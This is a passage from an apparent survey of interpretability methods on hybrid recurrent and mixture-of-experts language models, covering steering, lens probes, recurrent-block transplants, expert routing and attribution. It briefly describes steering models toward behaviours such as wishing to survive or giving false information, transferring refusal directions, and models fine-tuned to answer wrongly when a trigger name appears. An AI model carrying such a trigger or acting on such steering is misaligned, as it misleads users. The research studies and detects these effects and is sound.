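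The two papers may still be compatible. The functional similarity of 0.23 might reflect how features affect the output, which Wang and colleagues did not measure. Features could respond to the same text in both models but affect the output differently. To test this, someone would have to match features by their activations, as Wang and colleagues did, and then amplify or remove each pair in both models to see whether the outputs change in the same way.

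In another experiment, Mohan and colleagues disturbed the parts of each model that they had linked to factual knowledge. Mamba's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the answer, rose for all nine kinds of fact, by about 200% on average. GPT-2's perplexity fell for seven of the nine. Mohan and colleagues conclude that Mamba stores facts in fewer, more heavily shared places. But their headline increase of 394% matches only one of the nine kinds of fact in their results, and it is unclear whether the disturbance was equally strong in both models. Neither this result nor the 5% figure is a sound basis for rejecting a transfer.

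### Methods that work on recurrent models

A method can work on a new architecture even though earlier findings may not hold there. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested three methods from transformer research on Mamba and RWKV. All three worked to some extent, probably because they mainly need a residual stream, which both architectures have.

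The first method steers a model by adding a direction to its residual stream, similar to the refusal direction discussed earlier. The researchers compared Mamba 2.8B with BTLM-3B, a transformer trained on the same dataset. Across seven behaviours, such as expressing a wish to survive or giving false information, steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM. Some behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, hardly changed in either model. In a larger pair, steering had a weaker effect on RWKV-v5 7B than on Llama 2 7B for some behaviours, but the effect was more consistent.

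In recurrent models, researchers can also steer the recurrent state, not just the residual stream. Paulo and colleagues did this by adding a direction to the state. When they changed the state once, just before the reply, RWKV wrote a story about a dog in French instead of English. Steering both the state and the residual stream was only slightly more effective than steering one of them, perhaps because changes to the residual stream already alter the state.

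The second method, the tuned lens, reads a provisional prediction from each layer. It applies a learned linear map to the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and passes the result to the model's output matrix:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\left(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell\right) W_U$$

As in transformers, the predictions improved steadily from layer to layer. In Mamba, the earliest layers seemed to predict the token the model had just read. Paulo and colleagues trace this to Mamba's use of the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, as some dense transformers also do. A researcher who saw this pattern only in Mamba might wrongly attribute it to recurrence.

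The third method used versions of Mamba and BTLM fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes trained to find the right answer on prompts containing "Alice" could still find it on prompts containing "Bob", even though the model's output was wrong. This held in both models, including when the probes were trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones.

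These results make it reasonable to try residual-stream methods on a recurrent model. Paulo and colleagues found a new steering direction or probe for each model, so their results do not show that one from a transformer will work in a recurrent model without conversion. They also did not test methods that depend on attention patterns or feed-forward layers.

### How a hybrid model looks something up

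Developers of hybrids keep some softmax attention layers for precise retrieval, and earlier studies focused on those layers. Waleffe and colleagues (2024) found that including a small share of attention layers closes much of the gap with transformers on recall tests. Bick and colleagues (2025) traced retrieval to a few heads that collect information from the text, and found that in hybrids the softmax layers perform the final collection step.

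Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, studied what the recurrent layers contribute in two families of hybrid models: Qwen3.5, which uses Gated DeltaNet, and IBM's Granite 4.0, which uses Mamba-2. They gave the models a list of eight pairs, such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one word, such as "mango". Because the pairs were made up, a model had to read the answer from the prompt.

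The study's main example, Qwen3.5-9B, has 32 layers in a repeating pattern of three recurrent layers and one softmax layer. The researchers first cut the model off after each layer and read its prediction from there. Retrieval stayed at chance level until they kept layer 19 (counting from 0), a softmax layer they call the reader, and then rose to 67% of the full model's above-chance performance. Knowledge of science and common sense, by contrast, improved gradually with depth.

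Next they set the output of each block of three recurrent layers to zero but kept the feed-forward layers. Removing the first block reduced accuracy to 1%, even though every softmax layer was intact. This block seems to keep track of which word is at each position. Replacing it with a linear map that handled each token separately restored accuracy to 100%, but made the model considerably worse at ordinary text.

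After layers 16 to 18, just before the reader, were removed, the model still got every answer right. But its preference for the right answer over an alternative fell by half, and the share of the reader's attention on the correct pair fell from 0.83 to 0.06. Later softmax layers had compensated, so accuracy alone would have made the removed block seem unimportant.

In the transplant experiment, the researchers ran two prompts with the same list but different questions, one about "banana" and one about "ginger". They copied the output of the recurrent block at layers 16 to 18 from the last token of the banana prompt to the same place in the ginger prompt. In 99% of such pairs, the model then gave the value for "banana". The rate was 97–99% across three prompt formats, and transplanting any other recurrent block had no effect. Transplanting the output of only one of the three layers also failed,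 so a search that tested layers one at a time would have missed the effect.

Zeng and colleagues then tested how the block affects the reader. A softmax head needs a query from the last token and keys from the list. The reader picked the correct pair only about half the time when they computed the query without the block, but every time when they computed the keys without it. The block therefore mainly builds the query, which the softmax layer uses to find the answer.

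To trace the information one step further back, they also copied the recurrent state of layers 16 to 18 from one prompt to the other just before the last token, then let the model process that token normally. The answer switched in 99% of cases. Replacing the block's input at the last token had no effect. By the time the model reaches the last token, the state of these layers already contains the word the question is about.

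### Swapping blocks between Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0

Zeng and colleagues then tested whether this block could work in a model from a different family. As in the experiments with directions, they fitted linear maps between the two models' activations and left both models' parameters unchanged. They first inserted the output of the donor model's block into the receiver model. They then replaced the receiver's block with the donor's, so that the donor's recurrent layers processed the receiver's text.

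| Donor and receiver | Answers switched by donor's output | Accuracy without the block | With a linear map instead | With donor block, recurrent part off | With full donor block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B to Granite 4.0 1B | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| Granite 4.0 1B to Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B to Granite 4.0 7B | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
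| Granite 4.0 7B to Qwen3.5-9B | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

Accuracy stayed low when the researchers used a linear map alone and when they switched off the recurrent part of the donor block, so the fitted map does not explain the results by itself. In three of the four cases, the recurrent computation from one family clearly worked in the other. This is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than similar activations, because the transplanted block has to perform the computation in the other model.

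The fourth case was much less successful. Zeng and colleagues cut Qwen3.5-9B off after the reader so that later layers could not compensate, and the intact model then had an accuracy of 0.75. The Granite blocks raised accuracy from 0.35 to 0.46, about 28% of the way back to 0.75. Granite 4.0 7B splits this step across two blocks with a softmax layer between them, while Qwen3.5-9B relies mainly on one block. The researchers ran the two Granite blocks in sequence without the softmax layer, which may have broken the computation. Two models can therefore use the same kind of step but divide it too differently for a direct swap.

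### The same lookup in larger models

The division of work also changes with model size in the Qwen3.5 family. The figures below are averages over the three prompt formats. For the two largest models, Zeng and colleagues removed or transplanted all the relevant blocks together.

| Model | Blocks that build the query | Accuracy after removing them | Answers switched by transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
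| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

In models with up to 9B parameters, one block guides several readers, because the first reader influences the later ones. In the two largest models, different blocks guide different readers, and transplanting any single block no longer switches the answer. Studying only the 0.8B model would lead a researcher to expect, correctly, that recurrent layers build the query in the 27B model, but also to expect, wrongly, that one block controls the answer and that the model fails without it.

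The 35B model depends on these blocks much more than the 27B model does, so size is not the only factor. The 35B model is a mixture of experts with 3 billion active parameters, while the 27B model is dense. They also differ in depth and total size, so this comparison cannot show whether the mixture of experts causes the difference.

The task is also very simple. The prompts are short and the answers are single words, so the recurrent state has little to store. The same layers might behave differently on a long document. Zeng and colleagues also didn't test Kimi K3, which uses other kinds of recurrent and attention layers.

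### What fixed attention patterns leave out

A researcher who studied only the softmax heads of Qwen3.5-9B would find the reader, see it attend to "mango=wood", and correctly conclude that the model looks up the answer there. But she would miss the layers that determine which answer it looks up.

A standard attribution graph has the same gap because it fixes attention patterns. It would show information passing from "wood" to the output. But the recurrent block affects the answer mainly by changing the reader's query, which has no effect once the pattern is fixed. If she repeated the transplant with the pattern fixed, the reader would keep reading "wood", although the real model switches its answer almost every time. She should therefore test explanations of a hybrid by intervening in the full model, with attention free to change.

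Tan and colleagues' measure of direct effects would also tend to underestimate the block's importance, because it holds the output of later attention layers fixed. Their second search, for components that feed the important heads, could find the block if the search included recurrent layers as well as heads.

Splitting attention scores into pairs of features, as Kamath and colleagues did, would recover part of the explanation. It could show which features in the query match "mango" in the list, and whether the recurrent block wrote them. To trace those features back through the recurrent layers, a researcher could fix the gates, keys and queries of each Gated DeltaNet layer. The state would then depend linearly on the values, so she could add the layer to an attribution graph much as she would a softmax layer with a fixed pattern. The graph would show what information the layer carried forward,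 but not why it kept that information and erased the rest.

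## Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, component attribution can also attribute behavior to individual experts and to the router's choice of experts for each token. Gradients are less reliable in these models because a tiny change in a router score can swap one expert for another.

### How a router combines experts

Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, describe the standard design. A layer has $N$ experts, each a small feed-forward network $E_i$. The router multiplies the token's vector $h$ by a matrix to get a score for every expert, and the layer runs only the $k$ experts with the highest scores:

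$$s = W_r h + b_r, \qquad S = \mathrm{TopK}(s,k), \qquad g_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{j\in S}\exp(s_j)}, \qquad \Delta h = \sum_{i\in S} g_i\,E_i(h)$$

Suppose a layer has four experts and runs two of them. The prompt is "Someone who handles financial records is". The last column shows how much each expert would raise the logit of "an" relative to "a" if its weight were 1.

| Expert | Router score | Weight | Effect on "an" minus "a" |
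|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.73 | +1 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.27 | +2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0 | −1 |
| D | −1.0 | 0 | +0.5 |

The layer contributes $0.73 \times 1 + 0.27 \times 2 = 1.27$ in favour of "an". If a researcher patches an earlier attention head and C's score rises from 0.9 to 1.1, C replaces B, the weights become 0.71 and 0.29, and the contribution falls to $0.71 - 0.29 = 0.42$. This small change in one score removes two thirds of the layer's contribution. The gradient before the patch does not predict the drop, because the output does not depend on C's score while C is idle.

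Many real designs add a shared expert that runs for every token. *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) distinguishes two ways of weighting the chosen experts. Some models rescale the weights to add up to one, as in the example. Others, such as DeepSeek-MoE, take the softmax over all experts and don't rescale, so a rise in C's score slightly lowers the weights of A and B even when C isn't chosen.

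### Fixing the experts or letting them change

A researcher who patches a component in an MoE has to decide whether routing in later layers can change in response. Recomputing the routing measures the patch's total effect in the model as people use it, while keeping the same experts as before the patch measures only the effect that reaches the output through those experts. The difference between the two results is the effect of rerouting. In the example, the patch changes the layer's contribution by −0.85 when routing can change and by 0 when the experts are fixed.

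A researcher can fix the weights that the router assigns to the experts, much as an attribution graph fixes the attention pattern. The result then shows what the experts contributed to the output, but not why the router chose them.

Removing an expert can also mean different things, so two studies that report doing it may have measured different effects. The layer's contribution falls by 0.54 if the researcher sets B's output to zero, by 0.77 if she bans B and lets C take its place, and by only 0.27 if she runs A alone with a weight of 1. In its steering experiments, *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) recomputes the selection and rescales the weights after each intervention, which corresponds to letting C in.

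Patching an expert with its output from another prompt raises a further problem, because the router may not have chosen that expert for the other prompt. If it did not, the researcher has to run the expert separately to get an output to insert.

### Why gradients miss the effect of rerouting

In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much rerouting disturbs gradient estimates. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which runs eight of 256 routed experts in each layer, and Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which runs eight of 128. At the last token of a multiple-choice question, they replaced a running expert with an idle one in two or three layers. They recorded the change in the gap between the logits of the reference answer and its strongest rival, and compared it with a prediction from first and second derivatives at five points between the original and swapped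 routing. The table gives averages over 24 questions, with 32 combinations of swaps for each.

| | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of effect, later experts free | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Error of gradient prediction, later experts free | 0.055 | 0.122 |
| Size of effect, later experts fixed | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Error of gradient prediction, later experts fixed | 0.0002 | 0.0014 |

With free routing, the swaps changed the experts used in at least one later layer in 91.5% of cases in Qwen3.6 and 83.5% in Gemma 4, and the prediction for Qwen3.6 was off by about half the size of the average effect. Holding the experts in later layers fixed made the prediction almost exact, although the effects were nearly as large on average.

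More gradient samples did not help. Xu and colleagues explain why by following the output measure $f(t)$ as the change phases in from $t=0$ to $t=1$:

$$f(1)-f(0)=\int_0^1 f'(t)\,dt+\sum_j\left[f(\tau_j^{+})-f(\tau_j^{-})\right]$$

One expert replaces another at each point $\tau_j$. Gradients can estimate the integral but not the jumps at these points. In the four-expert example, if C's score rises steadily from 0.9 to 1.1, the switch comes at 1.0. The jump there is −0.81, while the integral accounts for only −0.04. In the experiment, increasing the number of samples from five to twenty reduced Qwen3.6's error only from 0.05692 to 0.05691.

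Attribution patching relies on such gradients, so it is riskier on an MoE than on a dense model. Xu and colleagues developed a correction that estimates the effect of later switches from the experts' recorded outputs. In a wider comparison on 158 questions, the correction cut the error by 60–63% on Qwen3.6 and 22–47% on Gemma 4. It also identified 79% of the five most influential combinations on Qwen3.6, up from 63%. But their implementation currently takes more compute than running the interventions, so direct patching is still better when a particular effect matters. They swapped experts only at the last token, so the size of the error for patched attention heads is unknown.

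Input attribution has the same weakness. Integrated gradients, a common method, adds up gradients between a reference input and the real prompt. The scores should sum to the change in the output between the two, a property called completeness. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) found that completeness failed on an MoE and traced the failure to the router's discrete choice. Freezing the routing brought the gap between the summed scores and the output change close to zero in some architectures, but a gap remained in the models with softmax routers, which suggests that switching was not its only source. A researcher can avoid the problem by deleting a word and running the model again, since the resulting change in output includes the effect of any rerouting.

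### How much the router's choice matters

Yoon and colleagues changed the router's choice of experts while keeping all parameters fixed. They used correct solutions that Qwen3-30B-A3B had written for maths problems. For one token and one layer at a time, they replaced the eight experts the router had chosen with each of 32 other sets of eight, drawn from the 32 experts with the highest router scores. They then measured the probability each set gave to the next token in the solution.

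In the last layer, the choice of experts hardly mattered for the 79% of tokens to which the alternative sets gave an average probability above 90%. The best set raised the probability from 99.6% to 99.8%. For the 7% of tokens with an average of 50% or less, it raised the probability from 40.2% to 60.6%. The router's own choice was the best of the 33 sets for only 0.8% of these tokens, while random guessing would pick the best set 3% of the time. Three other MoEs also had much larger gains on uncertain tokens than on confident ones.

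No router comes after the last layer, so these gains do not include any effect of later rerouting. But they are the best of many attempts, and a typical change of experts would help less or do harm. The result matters for choosing prompts, because someone who studies only prompts on which the model is confident could wrongly conclude that routing has little effect on its answers.

### Whether experts are easier to interpret than dense layers

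In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) make the most optimistic case for MoE interpretability. They compared neurons in MoE experts with neurons in dense feed-forward layers across 12 models and 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of code. For each concept, they trained a simple classifier on the activations of a few neurons. If one neuron was enough, they took this as evidence that it was dedicated to the concept.

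Single neurons in experts often did almost as well as larger groups, while dense models usually needed more neurons. This advantage was larger in models that run a smaller share of their experts, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6%, than in Mixtral-8x7B, which runs a quarter. OLMoE did better than the dense OLMo-7B, although the dense model uses about seven times as many parameters per token. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing, rather than total size, is the main cause of the advantage.

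But their method probably favours MoEs. For each concept, they reported the best result from any layer and, in an MoE, any expert. OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts, so they could choose from 1,024 experts, while a dense model has only one feed-forward layer per block. They also tested each expert only on the tokens its router sent to it, which may make the concept easier to recognise. An advantage for MoEs is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

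Next they tried to describe whole experts. They ranked texts by $g_i\,\lVert E_i(h)\rVert$, the size of what an expert adds to the residual stream, because an expert with a high router weight may still add little. A language model wrote a one-sentence label from each expert's top 20 texts, and a second model used the label to tell that expert's texts from those of other experts. Most labels scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1.

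They then tested the labels on OLMoE, using ten random experts from each of three layers (4, 9 and 14). For each expert, a language model wrote 20 test cases from the label alone, and the researchers checked them by hand. In one case, "We need to address the elephant in the room", the expert should run at "the" and promote "room". They ranked the layer's experts by direct logit attribution, which multiplies a component's output by the output matrix to estimate how much the component raises the target word's score.

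In most cases, the expert was the largest contributor or among the top eight. A top-eight rank is weaker evidence than it may seem because OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer, so any expert that runs and contributes positively to the target word is in the top eight. On prompts written for other experts, the tested expert was inactive 80% of the time. Random routing would leave it inactive 87.5% of the time, so this figure does not show that the router selected against it. The useful evidence is that the expert consistently ran on the prompts written for it.

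The test by Herbst and colleagues shows that the labels often predict when an expert runs and which word it promotes directly. They describe the test as causal, but they never removed an expert or changed its output. To show that the model depends on the expert, they would have to prevent it from running and see whether "room" becomes less likely, while leaving later experts free to change.

### Domains, tokens or tasks

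Researchers disagree about what experts specialise in. OLMoE's developers found specialisation by domain, such as scientific papers or code. Mixtral's developers found that routing followed syntax and individual tokens more than subject matter. *Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context* (2024) argues that the surrounding text also affects which experts the model selects.

Herbst and colleagues propose that experts specialise in narrow tasks. For example, expert 17 in layer 15 of OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. That task is only a small part of handling LaTeX. Some of their examples fit the other views better, such as an expert in layer 4 that handles mostly patent and legal text.

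To measure this, they grouped the vocabulary into 10 to 5,000 clusters. They compared the words each expert promotes with the average for its layer, using a divergence that is 0 when the two match and approaches 1 when the expert's words are very unusual. In late layers, the divergence was much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which they take as evidence that experts perform narrow tasks.

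That inference is weak, because splitting clusters into smaller ones can raise this kind of divergence but never lower it. An expert that specialises in biology would also tend to score higher with 5,000 clusters, since it promotes some biological words more than others. The random baseline corrects for experts that process few tokens, but not for this effect. The labels are better evidence for task specialisation than the scores are. Each of the three views may be right about different experts.

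None of these experts has an obvious counterpart in a dense proxy. A dense model may also close LaTeX brackets, but a researcher would have to find the neurons or features responsible.

### Attribution graphs with experts

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, built preliminary attribution graphs for MoE models, using individual neurons as nodes instead of transcoder features. They first inspected a few graphs by hand for Qwen3-Coder-Next and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. In many layers, one routed expert seemed to dominate, and its active neurons had a common theme. Both models are also hybrids with recurrent layers, so a difference from a dense transformer could come from the experts or the recurrent layers.

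Researchers measured the influence of experts in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which has no recurrent layers, using 23 short prompts. Each of the model's 30 layers has one shared expert and 128 routed experts. They summed the influence of each expert's neurons and calculated the Gini index, which is 0 when all experts have equal influence and approaches 1 when a single expert has all of it. The average was 0.92. It would have been 0.62 if the eight routed experts active on each token had shared the influence equally. The two most influential routed experts in a layer usually held more than half of the influence of all its routed experts.

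But the routed experts as a group had less influence than this suggests. In most layers, the shared expert held at least half of the total influence, and in layers 25–29 pruning removed every neuron from the routed experts. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that routed experts may matter little in some layers, or that their method of constructing the graph may miss these experts' influence. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by banning the routed experts in layers 25–29 and checking whether the model's answers change.

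This finding limits what labels for routed experts can explain. OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, two of the three models that Herbst and colleagues labelled, have no shared expert, but in Gemma 4, a complete set of labels for the routed experts could still leave out the most influential part of a layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski also describe the shared expert's neurons in the Qwen models as mostly responding to several unrelated concepts, like neurons in a dense layer.

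They also looked for neurons that respond to particular two-word phrases, and the results support the view that MoE neurons are more specific. In Gemma 4, the best-matching neuron activated most strongly on the right phrase in 20.1% of cases, compared with almost none in a dense Gemma 3 model.

They also advise against transcoders for MoEs. One layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 256 routed experts and one shared expert with 512 neurons each, or 131,584 neurons in total. They recommend at least four times as many features as neurons, but a typical transcoder for a model of this size has 262,144 features, only about twice as many. When they trained one on layer 26, 15.8% of its features closely matched single neurons, but these covered only a quarter of the layer's neurons. A researcher who wants to repeat a dense model's attribution graph on an MoE may therefore have to use neurons in both models,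 so that the graphs don't differ in method as well as architecture.

### Why influence estimates are harder

Influence scores depend on the gradient of the training loss. In an MoE, the part of this gradient for the parameters $\theta_i$ of expert $i$ includes only the tokens that reached it:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}\mathcal{L}(z)=\sum_{t\,:\,i\in S_t} g_{t,i}\,J_i(h_t)^{\top}\delta_t$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of experts chosen for token $t$ of example $z$, $J_i$ measures how the expert's output changes with its parameters, and $\delta_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. If the router never chose expert $i$, this part of the gradient is zero.

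Suppose "is" in the accountant prompt reaches experts A and B, while the tokens of a training sentence about an accountant reach only C and D. The sentence then gets no score through this layer's experts, although it may still get one through the attention layers and other shared parameters. This is more likely with short examples. If each token goes to eight of 256 experts and routing is even and independent, ten tokens would all miss a given expert 73% of the time, while 200 tokens would all miss it 0.2% of the time.

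A zero gradient correctly describes the effect of a very small change to the trained model. But removing the training example and retraining could alter the router and send the prompt to different experts. Influence functions assume that the output changes smoothly with the parameters, but the top-$k$ choice can make it jump. Yoon and colleagues note that routing tends to stabilise early in training, which may make these changes in routing less common for examples seen later.

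Routing is another reason a proxy can match its target's outputs but not its gradients. *Router Drift Control* (2026) describes two routes that differ in one expert but produce identical outputs because the two experts return the same result for the current token. Training on that token would send gradients to different experts depending on the route.

MoE developers often add a load-balancing term to the training loss to encourage the router to spread tokens across experts. This term depends on statistics for many tokens together, but the usual derivation of influence functions treats the loss as a sum of separate losses for each example. Removing a document could break this assumption by changing the balancing loss for other documents.

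Estimating curvature is also harder, because each expert adds its own parameters but processes only some of the tokens. The table shows how many tokens out of a million each routed expert would receive if routing were even.

| Model | Experts run per token / routed experts | Tokens per expert |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 8 / 64 | 125,000 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 / 128 | 62,500 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 8 / 256 | 31,250 |
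| gpt-oss-120b | 4 / 128 | 31,250 |

A researcher would need 32 million tokens to give each expert in Qwen3.6 one million on average, the number a dense layer gets from a sample of one million. Real routing is uneven, so some experts would still get far fewer. An expert that got no tokens would have an estimated curvature of zero, which has no inverse. Its score would depend on the constant that researchers add to make the inversion possible.

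EK-FAC handles each layer separately. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) explains that it also assumes a layer's inputs are independent of the gradients at its outputs. The paper lists extensions of the underlying method to convolutional, recurrent and graph networks, but none to MoEs. Applying EK-FAC to each expert separately would ignore the connection between an expert and the router that sets its weight. TRAK uses compressed gradients and so avoids curvature estimates for separate experts, but it still has the problems of missing gradients and jumps.

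There is some evidence that the curvature approximation can work. *SPHERE* (2026) compared it with curvature measured directly in the expert layers of a reinforcement-learning model and found a close match. *CAMEx* (2025) uses a similar approximation to merge experts. Neither study tests whether influence scores predict the effect of removing training data from a language model.

No published study appears to have made that test on an MoE language model. It would be feasible for fine-tuning, where a team could train OLMoE on several dozen subsets of a small dataset and calculate the linear datamodeling score. Repeating the test with each token's experts fixed during fine-tuning would show how much of the error comes from rerouting.

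### What researchers have checked on MoEs

The table compares results from dense models with the evidence so far on MoEs.

| Result from dense models | Evidence on MoEs |
|---|---|
| Basic copying circuits form early in training | Also found in one MoE of about one billion parameters |
| Gradients give a fair estimate of an intervention's effect | Very accurate in two models with later experts fixed, poor with routing free |
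| Integrated gradients add up to the change in output | Fails when routing can change |
| Single neurons often respond to several concepts | Less common in routed experts, though the comparison favours MoEs |
| Many transcoder features copy single neurons | Also found in one layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
| Features for a planned word help select the article before it | Not tested |
| A refusal direction from one model works in another | Not tested |
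| Small models rank training datasets much as larger ones do | Not tested |
| Influence scores help predict the effect of removing data | Not tested |

The results that haven't been tested on MoE models may well hold for them too. For example, a refusal direction acts on the residual stream, which MoE models also have, although adding the direction could change which experts later layers use. It would be fairly easy to test for planned words, because Hanna and Ameisen studied them in dense Qwen3 models, and the Qwen3 family also includes an MoE model, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

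Herbst and colleagues could not run the largest MoEs, such as DeepSeek-V3, but expect their findings to apply to these models because the routing is similarly sparse. However, DeepSeek-V3 runs about 3% of its routed experts per token, half the share of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which they describe as the sparsest model in their study. DeepSeek-V3 also has a shared expert, so their claim about it remains an extrapolation.

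## Testing whether a finding transfers and wording the claim

Many findings from dense models have not been tested on mixture-of-experts or hybrid models. A researcher who needs to rely on such a finding can test it herself, but first she has to decide what would count as the same finding in a different model.

### How mechanisms in two models can correspond

Researchers can't match mechanisms across models by attention head number, because the numbering is arbitrary even in models with the same design. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five axes along which mechanisms in different models can correspond.

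| Axis | What the two models have in common | Example of a claim about induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job | Both models have heads that continue a repeated pattern |
| Positional | The absolute or relative depth of the components | The heads are about halfway through both models |
| Developmental | When the components form during training | The heads form after about 2 billion tokens |
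| Relational | How the components connect to others | The heads use the output of earlier heads that attend to the previous token |
| Configurational | The region of parameter or activation space that the components occupy | The heads' matrices have a similar geometry |

Trott considers only the functional axis strictly necessary for saying that two circuits do the same thing. A finding can hold on that axis and fail on another. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) found all five induction heads of a small latent-attention model in layer 12, whereas earlier work on ordinary attention had found them in several layers. The paper suggests that they are all in one layer because their keys and values come from the same compressed vector. If so, a claim about what induction heads do would carry over to latent attention, but a claim about where they are would not.

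Trott also gives two criteria for mechanisms that are likely to recur. First, the mechanism's job should concern sequences of tokens, which are what the model works with, and should help the model predict the next token. Second, a simple operation should be able to extend to more abstract cases, so that it could help explain larger behaviours. Induction heads meet both criteria, since some may match kinds of token as well as exact repeats. Researchers still dispute how much induction heads contribute to learning from examples in a prompt.

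Some kinds of transfer probably do not require the first criterion. Refusal is a human category that has little to do with predicting web text, yet Armstrong and colleagues transferred refusal directions between dense models very successfully.

### Attention heads in 36 Pythia models

Trott tested the positional and developmental axes on 1-back heads, which attend from each token to the one just before it. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, the score of head $h$ is its average attention to the previous token:

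$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1)$$

The experiment covered nine random seeds at each of four Pythia sizes (14M, 70M, 160M and 410M). Trott measured every head at 16 checkpoints, most of them from the first 1,000 training steps, on ten English stories of about 1,000 words each.

The timing was very consistent. In all four sizes, the highest score in the model rose sharply around 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens, and a single curve fitted to all the runs explained 95% of the variance. The average correlation between two runs' curves was 0.99 within a size and 0.95 between sizes. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and faster, and reached higher scores.

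The heads' positions varied more. In the 14M model, the strongest 1-back heads appeared in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others, and positions were even less consistent across model sizes. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found a similar pattern for heads that help Pythia-14M interpret ambiguous words. The ability developed at a similar time in every seed, but the layer with the key heads varied.

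The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two curves that stay flat and then rise at a similar time will correlate strongly, and Trott gives no comparison with a different kind of head. The larger models may also score higher simply because they have more heads, since the highest of many scores tends to exceed the highest of a few. Pythia-410M has 384 heads, many more than the 14M model. Trott measured only where the heads attend and did not disable any, so the experiment does not show that the models use them in the same way.

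One objection to the wider project is that automated tools could search each new model for circuits, making generalisation unnecessary. Trott replies that researchers would still need a theory to describe how the models resemble each other. The objection has some force for open models, but nobody outside the company can search a closed one. Another objection is that comparing seeds within one small model family is too easy a test. Trott agrees that the case is simple and treats it as a lower bound, since a finding that fails between seeds has little chance elsewhere. That is reasonable, but it also means that success between seeds is very weak evidence that a finding holds for hybrids or mixtures of experts.

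A more practical objection is that most developers release only one run of each model. Trott answers that this makes the question harder to study but no less important. Having only one run still limits what a researcher can conclude. For example, nobody outside Alibaba can measure how much a finding would vary between seeds of Qwen3.5.

### A test procedure

The researcher first writes down exactly what she claims will transfer, including the axis, the prompts, the intervention and the expected effect. "Induction uses few heads" is too vague, because the number depends on the model and on how heads are selected. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) selects heads by their attention patterns and counts 3 induction heads in Pythia 1B and 11 in Pythia 410M. Its count for GPT-2 ranges from 3 to 6 depending on the threshold. *Architecture, Not Scale* found that breaking induction in Pythia-1.4B required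 disabling many more heads than that. The researcher therefore has to use the same rule for choosing heads in every model.

Next, she lists every difference between the studied model and the target, using configuration files and model cards. The list should cover training data, training length and post-training as well as layers. She then looks for intermediate models that change one of these at a time.

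Repeating the test on several seeds of the studied model, before comparing it with other models, shows how much disagreement to expect when nothing important has changed. Circuits can also change a great deal within a single training run. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tracked induction heads through the training of three models with about a billion active parameters. Only about a third of the heads that belonged to either the circuit that first formed or the final circuit belonged to both.

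She repeats the causal test at each step, because similar attention patterns are not enough to show that a finding transfers. Xu found that disabling some heads still affected the model even when those heads no longer passed the attention test for induction. *Position* (2026) describes an older case in which neurons that responded to a single class of input looked like a promising basis for interpretation but turned out to be a side effect of training.

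The intervention can target whole layers instead of heads. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) sets a layer's query and key matrices to zero. All its attention scores are then equal, so the layer averages the earlier tokens instead of choosing among them. The layer's importance is the resulting loss of retrieval accuracy:

$$\delta\mathrm{Recall}(\ell) = S(\mathcal{M}) - S\big(\mathcal{M}^{(-\ell)}\big)$$

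where $S$ is the average accuracy on several retrieval tests, $\mathcal{M}$ the intact model and $\mathcal{M}^{(-\ell)}$ the model with layer $\ell$ changed.

The test needs two kinds of control. A random control disables the same number of heads in the same layers, as Xu did. A mismatched control disables heads that matter for a different task, which shows whether the damage is specific to the claimed mechanism.

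The result should be a share of the native effect, as in the recovery measure for carried directions. Suppose that in an intermediate model, disabling the heads selected by the original rule lowers accuracy by 60 points. Random heads lower it by 5, and the best set of the same size that she can find by searching this model directly lowers it by 75. The rule then recovers

$$\frac{60-5}{75-5} = \frac{55}{70} \approx 79\%$$

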